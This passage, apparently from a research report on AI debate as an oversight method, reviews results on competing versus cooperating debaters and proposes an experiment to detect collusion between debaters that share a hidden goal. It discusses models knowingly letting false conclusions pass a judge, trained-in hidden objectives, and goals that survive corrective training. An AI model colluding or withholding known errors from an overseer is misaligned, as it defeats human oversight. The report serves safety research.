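| GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Debaters told to inform scored 12 to 37 points higher than those told to win. Their instructions also differed in other ways, but the aim seems to explain most of the gap. In a separate comparison, the informing debaters scored 85.6 without the requirements for checked quotations, stated confidence and self-criticism, while the competing debaters scored 57.3.

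The choice of score makes these gaps hard to interpret. About 62% of the responses contained errors, so a judge that flagged every response would have a precision of 0.62, a recall of 1 and an F2 of about 89, which is higher than any in the table. Competition may therefore have scored badly partly because it made the judge less willing to flag errors, so a lower F2 doesn't necessarily mean the judge was worse at telling good responses from bad ones. A separate analysis of the arguments supports the team's interpretation better. On disputed cases, an independent rater found that informing debaters made the largest share of supported claims, and competing debaters the largest share of contradicted ones.

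The paper also offers a proof that collaboration is at least as good as competition, but its assumptions favor collaboration. The team assumes that competing debaters settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the judge, in which their arguments carry no information, and that collaborating debaters settle on the best one. The team also defines the collaborators' payoff as the information they give the judge about the truth, so the proof doesn't cover collaborators who want something else.

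Cooperation doesn't always help, even when debaters have honest aims. When both debaters were GPT-4o-mini, trying to inform still worked better than trying to win, but every form of debate did worse than the model answering alone. The benefit of debate seems to come largely from combining models that make different mistakes, which copies of the same model can't provide. In Reedi and colleagues' experiments, prompts selected for winning did at least as well on new questions as prompts selected for helping the judge.

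### What the debaters cooperate towards

Cooperation sometimes helped, so a lack of opposition between debaters isn't necessarily a problem. It would be a problem if they cooperated to get a false answer accepted. Their shared aim should therefore matter more than whether they cooperate.

The experiments give this conclusion only weak support. Changing the debaters' aim from winning to agreeing raised F2 by 11 to 34 points, while changing it from agreeing to informing added only 0.6 to 2.6. Most of the measured benefit therefore came from ending the competition. Neither cooperative experiment gave the debaters a harmful aim, so the most important comparison, between harmless and harmful shared aims, is missing.

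Jiang and colleagues assume that their models generally follow instructions and reason reliably. They say that dishonest models would leave debate and disagreement resolution "similarly vulnerable", but disagreement resolution seems more vulnerable. In a debate, two models protecting a false answer have to keep up an argument, and the one defending the truth has to lose without making the judge suspicious. In disagreement resolution, the model with the true answer only has to switch to the false one. In the formula, t and d would both be close to zero on questions where the models were protecting a false answer, and so would the judge's accuracy.

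## What evidence would show how debaters with a hidden shared goal behave

An experiment could make that missing comparison by giving both debaters a known goal that conflicts with the truth, hiding that goal from the judge, and measuring what the debaters do when pursuing it means winning fewer debates. The design below is original to this report, except where a source is cited.

Suppose a proposer reads the data from a test of two invented database programs, Larch and Alder, and concludes which was faster. A critic reads the same data and responds. A judge that is worse at analysing data then votes on whether the conclusion is correct. As in Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training runs, the critic's reward is 1 minus the proposer's. The debaters' hidden shared goal is for judges to accept that Larch is faster. The experimenters ran the test, so they know which program was faster.

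The goal conflicts with the truth only in tests that Larch lost, so these are the affected topics. The goal and the truth agree in tests that Larch won, and the goal is irrelevant in tests of unrelated software. A shared goal should therefore lower judge accuracy only on the tests that Larch lost. If accuracy also fell on the tests that Larch won, then giving the models the goal probably made them worse at judging databases.

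### Where the goal comes from

The easiest way to give debaters a hidden shared goal is to state it in both debaters' instructions, which lets experimenters word it exactly and remove it whenever they like. But *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes capability, what a model can do, from propensity, what it tends to do. A model that misleads a judge when instructed to has shown only capability. The prompted tests of 2026 have the same limitation.

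Training the goal into the weights comes closer to the case people worry about. The main precedent is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), which trained a model to pursue a known reward-hacking objective and conceal it. Investigators who didn't know the objective then tried to find it, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. This method would help a debate experiment because the experimenters would know the model's goal as well as the correct answers to the questions.

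Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for one country's interests in policy discussions. They trained some on example conversations and others on invented documents describing the behaviour. They also trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. An AI investigator identified the behaviour 51.3% of the time on average for the easiest combination of training methods, and 22.2% for the hardest. A debate experiment should therefore instil the hidden goal in more than one way, because a result from a single training method might depend on that method.

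Having a hidden behaviour is also different from having a hidden goal. A model with a habit of praising Larch would praise it as proposer, but to help Larch as critic it would need a different behaviour, letting a false claim pass. Before running any debates, experimenters should check that the goal carries over to tasks that weren't in the training, such as choosing which of two reports a manager should read.

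Goals that arise unintentionally in ordinary training would be the most relevant, but nobody would know what they were, which topics they affected or which debaters had them. Experimenters could look for topics on which two copies of a model fail to challenge errors that a critic from another developer exposes. Shared blind spots would produce the same pattern, so this test could identify topics for closer study but couldn't show that the copies have a shared goal.

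Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that implanting a goal through narrow training may leave traces that make the resulting behaviour easier to find than one that emerged more diffusely. The implanted behaviour may also be easier to train away, so methods that work against an implanted goal might not work against an unplanned one.

### Neither, one or both

The central comparison is among debates where neither debater has the hidden goal, debates where only one does, and debates where both do. The one-debater condition needs two versions, one where the proposer has the goal and one where the critic does.

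The table gives invented figures for tests that Larch lost. The proposer is wrong 20% of the time without the shared goal and 70% with it. The judge accepts 90% of correct conclusions. It rejects 80% of wrong ones if the critic exposes the error, and 30% if the critic holds back.

| Who has the goal | Wrong conclusions proposed | Wrong conclusions rejected | Judge accuracy | Debates that end with a wrong conclusion accepted |
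|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 80% | 88% | 4% |
| Proposer only | 70% | 80% | 83% | 14% |
| Critic only | 20% | 30% | 78% | 14% |
| Both | 70% | 30% | 48% | 49% |

A wrong conclusion usually gets through only if the proposer offers it and the critic lets it pass. A single debater with the goal can do only one of these, and the other debater's ordinary incentive to win limits the loss of accuracy. A loss that appears only when both have the goal therefore indicates collusion. In practice, accuracy will probably also fall slightly when only one debater has the goal. Here those losses are 5 and 10 points, which add up to 15, but the loss when both have the goal is 40, so the evidence of collusion is the extra 25 points.

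Giving the hidden goal to only one debater also tests other explanations for a drop in accuracy. If accuracy fell as far when only the proposer had the goal as when both did, the judge would be failing to reject errors that an ordinary critic had pointed out. If it fell as far when only the critic had the goal, the critic's silence would be enough to explain the drop.

This comparison works less well when experimenters assign the sides. A debater with the hidden goal that has to defend the true answer can lose on purpose without its opponent's cooperation, because the opponent is already arguing for the false answer. Accuracy would then fall even when only one debater has the goal, so the proposer and critic format is better for this test.

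Experimenters should also control what each debater is told about the other. A proposer that isn't told it has an ally has more reason to give the true answer, so Kenton and colleagues' run with two misleading debaters could have understated the effect of a shared goal.

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) used a similar comparison outside debate. Two agents checked each other's computer code and were allowed to accept it only after seeing the complete log. The channel between them was too short to carry the log, but the reward usually favoured accepting. Cahyono counted an episode as collusive when both agents accepted anyway. After a pair had done this twice, Cahyono saved its history and resumed from it several times, changing one thing each time, so each pair served as its own baseline.

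In one test, the reward stopped and a new agent replaced one member of each pair. The original agents still accepted unverified work in 73%, 99% and 56% of their verdicts, depending on the model, while the new agents never did. Collusion disappeared by Cahyono's definition, although the original agent in each pair was still breaking the rule. A debate experiment should therefore record each debater's behaviour as well as the verdict. The study is a small preprint, and the agents' rewards were not opposed, so its design is more useful here than its results.

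### Whether the critic knew

If the critic didn't detect that the conclusion was wrong, its failure to object isn't evidence of collusion. The simplest control is to show the critic the data and conclusion, with no opponent or judge, and ask whether the conclusion is right. Models' answers vary, so experimenters should repeat the question several times.

Suppose both debaters have the hidden goal and the proposer gives 100 wrong conclusions. The critic recognises 70 of the errors when asked alone but exposes only 28 of those in the debates, leaving 60% of the errors it knew about unchallenged. A critic without the goal might expose 63 of the same 70, leaving 10%. This comparison is needed because a critic can recognise an error and still fail to explain it within the word limit. The other 30 errors are not evidence about collusion, since the critic didn't recognise them when asked alone.

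A critic with a trained-in goal might answer in Larch's favour even when questioned alone. A copy saved before the goal training avoids this problem, but its answers may not match what the later model believes. Documents praising Larch might have convinced the later model that Larch really is faster, in which case the later model's silence would be an honest mistake.

To tell whether a critic is unable to recognise errors or is withholding them, experimenters could train a copy of it against the answer key, as Kenton and colleagues did to find out whether their critic could label solutions correctly. If the copy recognises the errors after very little training, the critic probably had the ability already. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) likewise require evidence of a latent ability before they call a model's failure in training strategic.

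Cahyono's experiment shows how this kind of control can change the interpretation of a result. After repairing the channel so that complete logs would fit, he planted faults in one agent's work. Agents that had been colluding accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45, 0 of 45 and 2 of 45 cases. They had apparently learned that a summary was good enough, not that bad work should pass. In a debate experiment that only counted missing objections, researchers could mistake similar laxity for a shared goal.

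### What to measure

Experimenters should measure judge accuracy separately on topics that the hidden goal affects and topics that it doesn't. If accuracy falls from 76% to 66% on tests that Larch lost and from 77% to 75% on unrelated software, about 8 points of the first drop are linked to the goal. The other 2 points probably reflect general damage from the training.

Experimenters should also estimate how much reward the critic gives up by staying silent. They can take a debate in which the critic didn't point out an error it knew about, replace its critique with one from a copy that lacks the hidden goal, and have the judge vote again. If the original critique earned 0.3 and the replacement earns 0.8, the critic gave up 0.5 by staying silent. If both earn 0.3, it gave up nothing, and its silence is much weaker evidence that it values anything above winning.

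This measure requires a protocol in which a good critique makes a difference. Elasky and colleagues found cases in which a critic barely helped the judge even without a conflicting goal. Cahyono similarly abandoned two pilot experiments on pricing and auctions because fresh agents didn't reliably compete, so he couldn't tell lasting collusion from ordinary inertia. Before adding a hidden goal, experimenters need to know that debaters without one usually expose errors and that the judge usually responds.

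Verdicts can also miss some of the effect, so Holland and colleagues recommend evaluating the information in the whole transcript as well. Experimenters could ask judges before and after each debate which database they would choose for a new project, even though the debate was not supposed to settle that question.

Finally, following Marks and colleagues, investigators who don't know which debaters have the goal should examine pairs from every condition. Pairs without the goal are needed to count false alarms. Sheshadri and colleagues found that one of their tools often made models admit to misalignment they did not have, which sent the investigator after false leads. They also counted a run as successful if any of ten guesses was right, which is reasonable for comparing tools but too generous for deciding whether a particular pair is colluding.

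A critic's private remark in favour of Larch means little until someone has counted how often critics without the goal write the same thing. Summerfield and colleagues compare evidence drawn from a few striking remarks in models' private reasoning with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Individual feats excited researchers, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. When the psychologist Herb Terrace systematically recorded and counted a chimpanzee's signs, he found that its trainers had been unintentionally prompting the signs.

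### Changing the reward and training on wins

A critic that values winning should expose more errors as the reward for exposing them rises. In the λ model, the reward at which it stops withholding errors would indicate how strongly it values the shared goal. Experimenters should therefore run the same debates at several reward levels.

Changing the reward also makes the idea of a shared goal more informative. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that almost any behaviour can be described as the pursuit of some goal if one can choose any goal. Describing the debaters as one agent promoting Larch therefore needs to predict their behaviour under untried rewards better than describing them as two opponents does.

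But silence that doesn't change with the reward could also be a habit. In Cahyono's experiment, pairs of agents accepted unverified work in 83%, 100% and 100% of episodes with the reward, depending on which of three models was used, and in 56%, 100% and 97% after a notice that rewards had stopped. A 10-point penalty had no significant effect. An explicit message about the violation reduced the rate to 19% in one model, but only to 82% and 86% in the others. The rewards were points reported in the agents' prompts, and the models' weights never changed.

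Training the debaters to win would test whether stronger and more sustained pressure removes the shared goal. Both debaters would start with the goal and train on opposed rewards, while the experimenters tracked how often the critic exposed errors it knew about. The starting rate matters because training can reinforce exposing errors only if the critic sometimes does it. The goal might survive this training, since Jang and colleagues found that some trained-in underperformance survived reinforcement learning meant to remove it.

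The critic should face the same saved set of wrong conclusions at each stage of training. Otherwise, the proposer might learn to give correct answers, leaving few errors for the critic to expose or ignore. This probably happened in Kenton and colleagues' run with two misleading debaters. In their main runs, they matched proposers and critics from different stages to see whether each was still improving. The proposer seemed to stop improving after about 40% of training and the critic after about 25%. Matching later critics with earlier proposers would also help show whether a critic had become more likely to expose errors.

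Some affected topics should be left out of training to test whether its effects carry over to them. Suppose the debaters train on Larch's speed tests but not on its reliability tests. If the critic's rate of exposing known errors rises from 40% to 90% on speed and from 40% to 85% on reliability, the change has carried over. If the reliability rate stays near 40%, the critic has learned to expose only errors about speed, and training would protect the judge only on the topics it covered.

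Even a complete change in the debates wouldn't prove the goal was gone, because a stronger motive to win might outweigh it. Experimenters could repeat the earlier check outside debate and see whether the model still chose reports that favoured Larch. They should also train a second pair for the same number of steps on debates about unrelated software. If the goal faded just as much in that pair, the change probably came from further training in general, not from rewards for exposing errors about Larch.

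Buhl and colleagues recommend this general approach for exploration hacking. They suggest building models that deliberately fail to explore, then testing whether a proposed remedy makes them explore. If the remedy worked on a wide range of such models, developers would have some evidence that it would work on a model whose goals they didn't know.

### How many debates the test would need

An effect as large as the one in the invented table would be obvious after a few dozen debates. A more subtle effect would take far more. Suppose judge accuracy on affected topics is p₁ when neither debater has the goal and p₂ when both do. The number of debates needed in each condition is approximately

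(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. With p₁ at 76%, the accuracy of Khan and colleagues' language-model judge, and p₂ at 70%, the calculation is

7.84 × (0.1824 + 0.2100) / 0.0036 ≈ 855.

Detecting a fall to 66% would take only about 320 debates per condition, because the difference is 10 points instead of 6 and the formula divides by its square.

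These numbers are large enough to detect a drop in accuracy, but not to show that the drop occurs only when both debaters have the goal. To show that, experimenters have to compare the drop when both have it with the sum of the drops when each has it alone. If accuracy is 70% when both have the goal and 76% in the other three conditions, this comparison needs about 1,650 debates per condition, or 6,600 in total.

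The formula assumes that the debates are independent, but ten debates about the same test of Larch are not, because some tests are harder to analyse than others. If the outcomes of debates on one question have a correlation of 0.1, running ten debates per question raises the required number of debates by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, from 855 to about 1,625. Using the same questions in every condition removes part of this problem, because every condition then includes the same hard questions.

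A study with human judges could also need many participants. Carro and colleagues had each participant in their 2026 study judge only one debate, so that one debate couldn't affect a participant's verdict on another. Under that design, 855 debates in each of four conditions would take 3,420 people, compared with 507 in their whole study. Model judges are much cheaper, but repeated verdicts from one model share its weaknesses.

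If the hidden goal is trained into the debaters, experimenters would need several independently trained pairs and should calculate the uncertainty across pairs. Thousands of debates between one pair would measure that pair precisely, but another pair trained in the same way might behave differently. Cahyono took a similar precaution by calculating his intervals across 15 saved histories per model instead of treating every episode as separate evidence.

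### What the results would mean

The table lists the main results that the test could produce on affected topics.

| Result | Most likely explanation | Bearing on debate |
|---|---|---|
| Large loss only when both debaters have the goal, and the critic knew about the errors | Collusion | Against relying on opposed rewards |
| Large loss only when both have the goal, but the critic didn't know | The goal training changed the critic's beliefs | Little either way |
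| Equally large loss when only the proposer has the goal | The judge can't use the critic's objections | Against this judge or protocol |
| Silence at first, then exposure after training on wins, including on topics left out | The reward overcame the goal | In favour |
| Exposure only on topics included in training | The critic learned a narrow exception | In favour only where training continues |
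| No loss at any stage | The goal was too weak, the models were too weak, or debate worked | Depends on further checks |

The strongest evidence against debate would be a capable critic that knowingly gives up a large reward to protect a false answer, and keeps doing so after long training. This would show that opposed rewards cannot be relied on to remove a hidden shared goal once a model has it. We still wouldn't know how often ordinary training produces such goals, because the experimenters would have given the critic this one deliberately.

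The best evidence for debate would come from an experiment in which the shared goal clearly affects both models' choices outside debate. If the critic then learned to expose errors on every affected topic, including those left out of training, and this held for goals instilled in several ways, developers would have good reason to think that competition can overcome at least some shared goals. It would also be encouraging if the debaters competed from the start, provided that the goal was strong enough to give them a reason not to.

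A null result from weak models would be much less informative. A weak critic might not notice the error, might not realise that letting it pass would serve the goal, or might be too inconsistent to pursue any goal across a debate. A more capable model could behave differently for these reasons, so finding no collusion in an 8-billion-parameter model would be only weak evidence that a frontier model wouldn't collude.

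Prompted goals have a similar problem. Kenton and colleagues' proposers followed their misleading instructions at first and learned to ignore them during training, but this is little evidence of whether a goal in the weights would survive training. Experimenters should also include some debates in which they explicitly tell the critic not to object, to confirm that their measures can detect silence before they interpret a null result.

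Even a well-designed experiment that finds no collusion can't rule out rates too low for its sample size to detect. If experimenters examined 855 independent debates and found no collusion, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.35%, or 3,500 cases in a million debates, using the standard 95% upper bound of 3 divided by the number of cases. Buhl and colleagues' safety case depends on how many bad actions an AI research agent would need to sabotage a project and how many it could take before further training corrected it. A rate that could be acceptable if sabotage required hundreds of bad actions could therefore be dangerous if one were enough.
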